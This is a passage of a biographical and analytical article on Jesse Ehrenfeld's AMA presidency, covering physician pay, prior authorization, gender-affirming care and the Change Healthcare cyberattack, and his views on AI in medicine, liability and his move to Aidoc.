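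Ehrenfeld overstated a fall in fees when he said that few businesses could survive "a 26-percent drop in revenue". The figure is the drop in the inflation-adjusted fee for a service, not in a practice's income. A practice can see more patients or provide more services, and most also treat patients with other insurance. The figure does support his narrower point that fees had fallen far behind costs.

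In his farewell speech in June 2024, *Immediate Past President Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, address* (2024), Ehrenfeld said the AMA had managed to "claw back half of the planned cuts for 2024". He now put the fall since his time in medical school at 29 percent. He reported growing support in Congress for reform, but no new law linking fees to costs.

A year later his successor, Bruce Scott, still called the payment system broken but told the House that Congress was close to making the link, according to Healthcare News' *AMA President Urges Physicians to Turn Anger into Action*. The seven member societies behind the 2026 resolution argued that major AMA lobbying efforts had produced legislation that "profoundly negatively impacted" physicians' pay. Their evidence included an AMA letter to Congress dated eight days after Ehrenfeld took office.

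The societies complained mainly about management. They wanted staff to report to the Board weekly and consult it before negotiating major changes with federal officials. Ehrenfeld's claim about the 2024 cuts partly answers them, since it implies that physicians would have done worse without the lobbying. Neither side shows what Congress would have done if the AMA had stayed out or bargained differently.

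### Prior authorization

Many insurers control costs through prior authorization, which requires physicians to get approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. In *5-step solution to address physician shortage*, a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on October 25, 2023, Ehrenfeld said that physicians and their staff spend an average of two business days a week on the paperwork. In an AMA survey, nearly 80 percent of physicians said patients had abandoned treatment because of prior authorization.

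These figures come from physicians who dislike the process, and the association that reported them campaigns against it. They are fairly good evidence that the burden is common, but they don't show how many of the treatments were necessary or how much money the checks save.

The AMA made more progress on prior authorization than on Medicare fees. It supported a federal bill for older patients, tighter federal regulations and new state laws. About a dozen states had adopted broad reforms by November 2023, many using the AMA's model bill. UnitedHealthcare and Cigna, two of the largest insurers, each cut the number of their requirements by at least 20 percent, according to Ehrenfeld's farewell speech. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also issued a rule that shortened decision times for government-regulated plans. Ehrenfeld said the rule would save an estimated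 $15 billion over ten years.

He told the delegates that this "simply would not have happened without AMA advocacy". The AMA had a model bill, so its influence on state laws is easy to believe, but the insurers acted voluntarily and he gave no evidence of why they did. The reforms also left much of the problem in place, and in June 2025 Scott still described prior authorization as out of control.

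### Burnout and the physician shortage

The Press Club speech was Ehrenfeld's fullest statement on the workforce. He said that about two in three physicians had reported burnout during the pandemic, the highest level the AMA had recorded, and that one in five had planned to leave medicine within two years. More than 83 million Americans lived in areas without enough primary care physicians. HealthLeaders' report on the speech cited the Association of American Medical Colleges' projection of a shortage of 37,800 to 124,000 physicians by 2034.

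The range is wide, and the survey asked physicians about their intentions at an unusually bad time. It does not show that a fifth of them actually left. Conditions that already existed are stronger evidence of a shortage. By Ehrenfeld's figures, for example, 90 percent of counties had no pediatric ophthalmologist.

Ehrenfeld asked Congress for higher Medicare fees, less paperwork, more residency places, help with student loans and easier immigration for foreign-trained physicians, who make up about a quarter of the workforce. One bill he supported would have recovered 15,000 unused immigrant visas for physicians. He also urged licensing boards and employers to stop asking about past mental illness and ask only about current conditions that could endanger patients. In a survey he cited, four in ten physicians said they had avoided treatment for fear that a board or employer would find out.

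In his farewell speech, Ehrenfeld cited 72 health systems, hospitals and medical groups that the AMA had recognized for efforts to reduce burnout, but he did not report that any of the workforce bills had passed. Scott was still describing burnout as an epidemic in 2025.

Warning about a shortage is in some tension with trying to stop other professionals from filling the gaps. The AMA opposes "scope of practice" bills, which would let nonphysicians do work usually reserved for physicians, such as eye surgery by optometrists. Ehrenfeld testified against such expansions at a House hearing on veterans' care in September 2023, and later said the AMA had helped defeat more than 100 bills that year.

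Ehrenfeld answered in his inaugural address that the goal should not be "lesser quality care to more people". That objection is reasonable if the care is worse, which may well depend on the task. An optometrist performing surgery raises different concerns from a nurse managing a routine illness. But in his main speeches as president, Ehrenfeld gave no figures comparing patient outcomes and did not say what patients should do where no physician is available.

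### Abortion and gender-affirming care

Ehrenfeld treated state limits on abortion and on gender-affirming care (medical treatment that supports a transgender person's gender identity) as one problem. AMIA quotes him calling them "a continuum of government overreach into patient-physician decision making". At the Press Club he counted 14 states with outright abortion bans, seven with partial bans, and 22 with laws restricting or banning gender-affirming care. He said the laws confused physicians, exposed them to threats and influenced where young doctors chose to train. He gave the example of a physician he had recruited to lead Vanderbilt's LGBTQ clinic, who had quit under political pressure and moved to another state.

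The AMA wanted states to stop criminalizing care it considered safe and well supported by evidence. Ehrenfeld reported no progress on either set of laws in his farewell speech. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming care for minors (Michigan Public, *Trump administration lauds plastic surgeons' statement on trans surgery for minors*, 2026). By March 2026, according to the AMA Board's newsletter, a number of hospitals had paused or ended some or all of their gender-affirming services.

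The most serious criticism of the AMA's position concerns the evidence behind it. Ehrenfeld had described the restricted care as "backed by science and many years of evidence", without separating surgery from other treatment or minors from adults. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Position Statement on Gender Surgery for Children and Adolescents* (2026), issued on February 3, advised against such surgery for minors. The AMA then agreed that surgery should generally wait until adulthood. It said the evidence on surgery in minors was "insufficient for us to make a definitive statement", according to Axios' *Plastic surgeons urge against surgeries for trans youths* (2026).

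Critics took this as a reversal, but the AMA denied it. In a newsletter quoted in The Washington Stand's *American Medical Association Still Supports Trans Procedures for Minors* (2026), the Board said that its policy was unchanged and that its response was meant to preserve access to care. David Aizuss, the Board's chair, wrote that the AMA still considers gender-affirming care medically necessary, according to the Washington Examiner's *AMA flip-flops on gender surgeries for minors*. Not all other medical groups have followed the surgeons. Axios reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics still regards surgery as an option for some young people.

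The AMA does not contradict itself by supporting gender-affirming care in general while finding the evidence for one kind of it too weak. But its 2026 statement means that Ehrenfeld's 2023 claim was too broad, at least for surgery in minors. The statement does less to weaken his separate objection to government interference, because weak evidence may be a good reason for physicians to wait but does not settle whether a legislature should ban the treatment.

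### The Change Healthcare cyberattack

In February 2024 a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that transmits claims between medical practices and insurers. Practices could still treat patients, but many could not bill for the work or check whether a patient had coverage.

In early March, on the twelfth day of the shutdown, the AMA asked the federal health department to use any available emergency funds to support physicians. It cited a digital-risk firm's estimate that the outage was costing health care providers more than $100 million a day. When the department announced its first measures, Ehrenfeld called them "a welcome first step" in *AMA on HHS response to Change Healthcare cyber incident* and asked for advance payments to physicians.

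CMS soon provided advances on Medicare claims, and by March 14 the AMA was praising the program as helpful, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Hospitals and similar institutions received more than $2.55 billion, while physicians, equipment suppliers and others in the same payment category received about $717 million. CMS had recovered over 96 percent of the total by June 17, when it announced that the program would close in July (CMS, 2024).

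Many small practices apparently got little help after the Change cyberattack. In AMA's *Physicians struggle to keep practices afloat after Change cyberattack*, a survey from March 26 to April 3, 55 percent of respondents said they had used personal funds for practice expenses, and 31 percent could not make payroll. Only 12 percent had received assistance from CMS, compared with 25 percent from UnitedHealth or its Optum division. Ehrenfeld said the results showed "in stark terms, that practices will close".

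The survey can't support such a firm prediction. Its roughly 1,400 respondents were not a random sample, and practices in trouble had more reason to answer. Only 15 percent had reduced their hours. The survey is still good evidence that many practices were having serious difficulties after UnitedHealth had said claims would be flowing again. In a follow-up survey, which the AMA also called informal, 60 percent of respondents still had trouble verifying patients' eligibility (AMA's *Advocacy Update spotlight on Change Healthcare cyberattack adverse impact* (2024)).

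The attack exposed the data of 192.7 million people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack lawsuit withstands dismissal bid*. In December 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let parts of two consolidated lawsuits proceed, one by patients and one by medical providers. The providers' claims include the late payments that Ehrenfeld had complained about, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Stuck With Provider, Patient Suits Over Data Breach* (2025). Hughes's *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (August 2026) reports another suit by two shareholder groups, who allege that UnitedHealth ignored the security lapses that led to the attack.

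## Positions on artificial intelligence in medicine

Ehrenfeld has supported AI in medicine for as long as he has written about it, but his view of which uses are ready for patients has changed. In 2023 he wanted AI used for paperwork and diagnosis left to physicians. He now works for a company whose software looks for urgent findings on medical scans.

### Editing the Journal of Medical Systems

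In June 2013, Ehrenfeld became editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Medical Systems*, which publishes research on health care computing, according to VUMC News' *Ehrenfeld to edit health care computing, IT journal* (2013). He succeeded Ralph Grams, the pathologist who founded the journal in 1977.

He probably gave up the post in 2024. According to the catalog of KB, the Dutch national library, volume 48 opened with a joint message from the outgoing and incoming editors, listed under Allan Simpao's name. The outgoing editor was presumably Ehrenfeld, and dblp's *Journal of Medical Systems, Volume 48* dates the volume to 2024. Aidoc (2026) called him "Emeritus Editor-in-Chief" when it hired him. An undated biography from Oxeon, a health care recruiting firm, still lists him as editor, but it also lists his old Wisconsin posts and is probably out of date.

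In *Systems, Technology and the Critical Need for Rigorous Evaluation*, Ehrenfeld (2014) paid tribute to Grams and, as the title indicates, called for proper testing of medical technology. His own group had recently done such testing when it simulated a warning system for a crowded recovery unit and recommended against building it.

In *The Role of Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Detecting and Preventing the Spread*, Long and Ehrenfeld (2020) argued for using AI against the new coronavirus. The editorial appeared on February 4, 2020, five weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, so they could only discuss what AI might do. Ehrenfeld was then chair of the AMA's Board, and the title uses the AMA's preferred term for AI.

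Ehrenfeld was more cautious in a 2021 editorial on facial recognition, also written with a colleague. They wrote that hospitals could use the technology to identify patients, control access to records or detect pain. But masks hid much of the face, and one system's accuracy fell from 99.77 percent to 39.55 percent when it could use only the area around the eyes. The editorial cited a 2011 paper for these numbers, so they were a poor guide to the systems of 2021.

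The paper's argument about bias was stronger. In a 2019 federal evaluation, facial recognition algorithms misidentified Asian Americans and African Americans 10 to 100 times as often as white Americans. In a hospital, such a mistake could put one patient's data in another's record. Ehrenfeld and his co-author wanted developers to build and test the systems with more diverse faces, but did not call for a ban.

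Ehrenfeld has also co-chaired the AI committee of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation since 2020, according to his CV, which he last updated in January 2024. The association writes technical standards for medical devices. Manufacturers use such standards to help show regulators that a product is safe.

### ChatGPT and paperwork

In March 2023, three months before he became AMA president, Ehrenfeld and a neurosurgeon published an editorial on what ChatGPT should and should not do in medicine. Researchers had just reported that ChatGPT could pass the U.S. medical licensing exam. The two physicians were unimpressed because exam questions describe textbook patients. They wrote that real patients have complicated histories and different goals, and that physicians also learn from patients' body language and tone of voice.

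They concluded that AI could not yet diagnose or treat disease and that trying to make it do so was "the wrong approach". They wanted AI to "de-tether" physicians from their computers instead. For example, as a physician wrote a note, the software could fill in the orders and billing codes for the physician to accept or change. It could also summarize a patient's history and pick out the important messages in an inbox.

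The editorial's case against AI diagnosis is much weaker now. The editorial said that an algorithm based on probabilities would never look for rare diseases. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system had solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20 percent for physicians who worked without reference material. These were written cases, not patients in a clinic, so the result does less to weaken the editorial's point about body language and tone.

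The editorial also separated paperwork from care too sharply. If AI leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's history, the physician may prescribe the wrong drug. Asking the physician to check the summary reduces this risk, but checking uses some of the time the software saved.

The editorial's position that AI must not add pop-ups questioning a physician's decisions is a little surprising, given Ehrenfeld's own research. Vanderbilt's glucose reminder, which he helped evaluate, interrupted anesthesiologists when a measurement was missing, and they then measured glucose much more often. He might distinguish a reminder about a forgotten task from a challenge to a decision, but the editorial did not discuss the difference.

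Others in medicine also expected paperwork to be the first use of AI. In the American Medical Association (AMA) article *Why generative AI like ChatGPT cannot replace physicians*, which recommended Ehrenfeld's editorial to readers, John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic described finishing an hour's task in five minutes with AI, but said people would still have to correct the facts in the text. A few months later, *ChatGPT is not the solution to physicians' documentation burden* (Preiksaitis, Sinsky and Rose, 2023) took the opposite view. Christine Sinsky worked at the AMA, so opinions differed within the association too.

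### The AMA's principles of November 2023

The AMA uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist physicians, not replace them. Its House of Delegates adopted its first policy on the subject in 2018 and added positions on regulation, payment and liability in 2019. After ChatGPT became popular, the AMA drew up broader principles. The Board of Trustees, on which Ehrenfeld sat as president, approved them on November 14, 2023, and the AMA published them two weeks later.

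| Subject | What the AMA asked for |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Coordinated rules across government, with a role for hospitals, medical societies and developers |
| Transparency | Disclosure, required by law where possible, of how developers designed and tested a tool, and a record of its use when it affects care |
| Generative AI | Hospital rules on its use before staff start using it |
| Privacy | Protection of patient data from the first stage of design |
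| Bias | An active search for bias in algorithms, and correction of it |
| Liability | Limits on physicians' liability, in line with existing malpractice law |
| Insurers | No automated decisions that reduce access to needed care, override clinical judgment or remove human review |

The principles set out what the AMA's staff should argue for in dealings with Congress, federal agencies and companies, but are not binding on anyone.

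The AMA made its demand on insurers in response to a dispute over automated claim reviews. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that physicians at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The AMA's position would allow insurers to use algorithms but require a person to review the individual patient's case before a refusal.

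Ehrenfeld's editorial from that same month was more favorable to insurers' algorithms, suggesting that insurers could replace much of the prior authorization process by using AI to find surgeons who consistently operated for good reasons. The two positions are compatible if the software only speeds up approvals, but they conflict if a low score makes it harder for a surgeon's patients to get treatment.

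The editorial and the AMA's principles differ more on regulation. In the editorial, Ehrenfeld and his co-author called for a competitive market and "regulatory flexibility" from the FDA, with lighter rules for software that helps with workflow than for software that diagnoses. The AMA also accepts that rules should depend on risk, but its principles put much more weight on government oversight and mandatory disclosure. Ehrenfeld's co-author had research funding from the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favors free markets, and Ehrenfeld declared none. When Ehrenfeld presented the AMA's principles that November, he spoke of risks that required active governance. This may reflect a change of mind or his duty as president to speak for the association.

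In November 2024, after Ehrenfeld's presidency, the AMA House of Delegates adopted a detailed policy based on the Board's principles. In June 2025, it called for clinical AI tools to give explanations that physicians can understand and act on, and for an independent body, not the developer, to judge whether a tool does so. The AMA opened a Center for Digital Health and AI that October.

The demand for explanations is harder to meet than the earlier demand for disclosure. A company can publish its test results without knowing why its software flagged a particular scan. Software can also give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, so an independent judge would have to check more than whether physicians find the explanation convincing.

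### Who pays for a missed diagnosis

Of the AMA's positions on AI, physicians have the most obvious stake in the one on liability. Suppose a hospital uses AI to move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. One night, the software fails to flag the scan of a patient with internal bleeding, and the patient dies.

If the radiologist read the scan in time but missed a bleed that a competent colleague would have seen, the family can sue the radiologist for malpractice. The hospital will usually be liable too if it employs the radiologist. The software's failure is a weak defense because the radiologist was responsible for reading the scan, and the software was only meant to sort the queue. The AMA's policy would change little here, since it leaves physicians responsible for their own negligence.

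Suppose the software put the scan near the bottom of the list, and it waited three hours before the radiologist read it correctly. The radiologist has done little wrong, so the family has a better claim against the hospital, which could have limited how long any scan waited, or against the developer.

A claim against the developer would be difficult. American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product under product liability law. The family would also have to show that the software was defective, and one missed bleed may not be enough if the developer had disclosed that the tool misses some.

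Under the AMA's 2019 policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a system's risks and prevent the harm. That could be the developer if it had hidden a weakness in the software, or the hospital if it had set up the radiologists' queue badly. The policy would also hold the hospital liable for the resulting harm if it had required radiologists to read cases in the software's order and so kept them from reducing the risk.

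The AMA is strictest about autonomous systems, which make a diagnosis without a physician. It says their developers must accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance to cover it. The software in this example would not count as autonomous, because a radiologist still reads every scan. Many hospital tools now work this way, so the liability rule, which is the AMA's clearest, does not cover them.

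Under these rules, physicians would face fewer lawsuits and perhaps lower insurance premiums, while developers and hospitals would pay more. The benefit to physicians does not make the position wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether patients would benefit too.

Limiting physicians' liability for relying on AI could harm patients. A physician who can't be sued for relying on AI has less reason to check it. And if the law limits physicians' liability before it becomes easier to sue developers, some injured patients may be unable to collect damages from anyone. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license physicians, took a stricter view than the AMA. It said that physicians who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations and accountable for harm that results.

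The AMA responds that physicians often cannot judge the risk. They cannot inspect the data behind a commercial tool, and a contract may prevent customers from discussing the tool's faults. The AMA says a company that enforces such a contract should be liable for harm the tool causes. It also argues that physicians will avoid useful tools if they may have to pay for errors they could not have detected.

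This answer is convincing when a defect is hidden or physicians are required to use the system. It is much weaker when a physician chose the tool, knew its error rate and had time to check the result. The AMA's general principle, that liability should rest with whoever has control, would then make physicians partly responsible. The AMA's call to limit physicians' liability is harder to defend in these cases unless patients have another way to recover their losses.

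Federal regulators have also left some duties with physicians. A rule issued in May 2024 requires hospitals and practices that receive federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use, even when someone else developed them.

### The move to Aidoc

On January 7, 2026, Aidoc announced that Ehrenfeld had become its chief medical officer. Stempniak reports that the company was founded in 2016 and is based in New York. Its main product, aiOS, connects AI tools to a hospital's scanners and electronic records. The tools flag urgent findings for the staff who need to act. Ehrenfeld's job is to help hospitals replace collections of separate AI products with a single system of the kind Aidoc sells.

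Aidoc said that more than 1,600 hospitals used its software and that it had analyzed over 100 million patient cases. These figures measure the company's size, not whether patients did better. Aidoc had also asked the FDA for "breakthrough" status for software that checks abdominal scans for several conditions. This status only gives a company faster and closer contact with the agency during its review. It does not allow the company to sell the product, although Axios called it "breakthrough approval".

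Aidoc's undated biography, *Jesse Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH*, lists him as the company's global chief medical officer. Aidoc's announcement and Stempniak's report are both from January 2026, so they do not show whether he still holds the post.

In the announcement, Ehrenfeld said he was joining because Aidoc had built "technology physicians trust". He expected foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, to get far more value from medical images. In 2023, he had considered AI for diagnosis the wrong approach. The technology had improved a great deal since then, which is a good reason to change his mind, but he also now had a job that depended on the new view.

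Other parts of his message have barely changed. In a podcast summarized by Oxeon, he said that good AI works in the background and does not add clicks, much as he had written in 2023. He described one of his early tools, which was technically sound but failed because it did not fit how clinicians worked. He also said that physicians who use AI will replace those who don't, as the radiologist Curtis Langlotz had said of radiologists years earlier.

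Ehrenfeld now puts less emphasis on evaluation. According to Oxeon, he thinks the main problem with AI in hospitals is that the tools "collect dust", not that they fail to work. But a hospital still needs to know whether a tool improves care before trying to get everyone to use it, as Ehrenfeld's own study of the recovery unit showed. Faster alerts may also do little if no surgeon or operating room is free.

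Ehrenfeld recognizes that clinical AI is riskier than administrative AI and needs more trust from physicians. But neither Aidoc's announcement nor Oxeon's summary includes any comment from him on who should be liable when the software is wrong or how strictly the government should regulate it. These omissions matter, though they are unsurprising in promotional material, because the AMA wants to shift more liability to developers such as Aidoc.

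Stempniak's report on the appointment mentions no concern about a conflict of interest. There is clearly potential for one, because Aidoc can use a former AMA president's reputation to win the trust of physicians and hospitals. Aidoc described Ehrenfeld as having "recently concluded" his presidency, which had ended 19 months earlier. He probably stayed on the AMA Board as immediate past president until June 2025, about seven months before the announcement.

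There is no sign that Ehrenfeld shaped AMA policy to suit a future employer. The policy on liability was against developers' interests, and the AMA had adopted its main parts in 2019. He had an earlier tie to the industry through the AMA. According to his CV, he sat on the board of Health2047, a company the AMA had founded to start health technology businesses, from 2017 to 2020.
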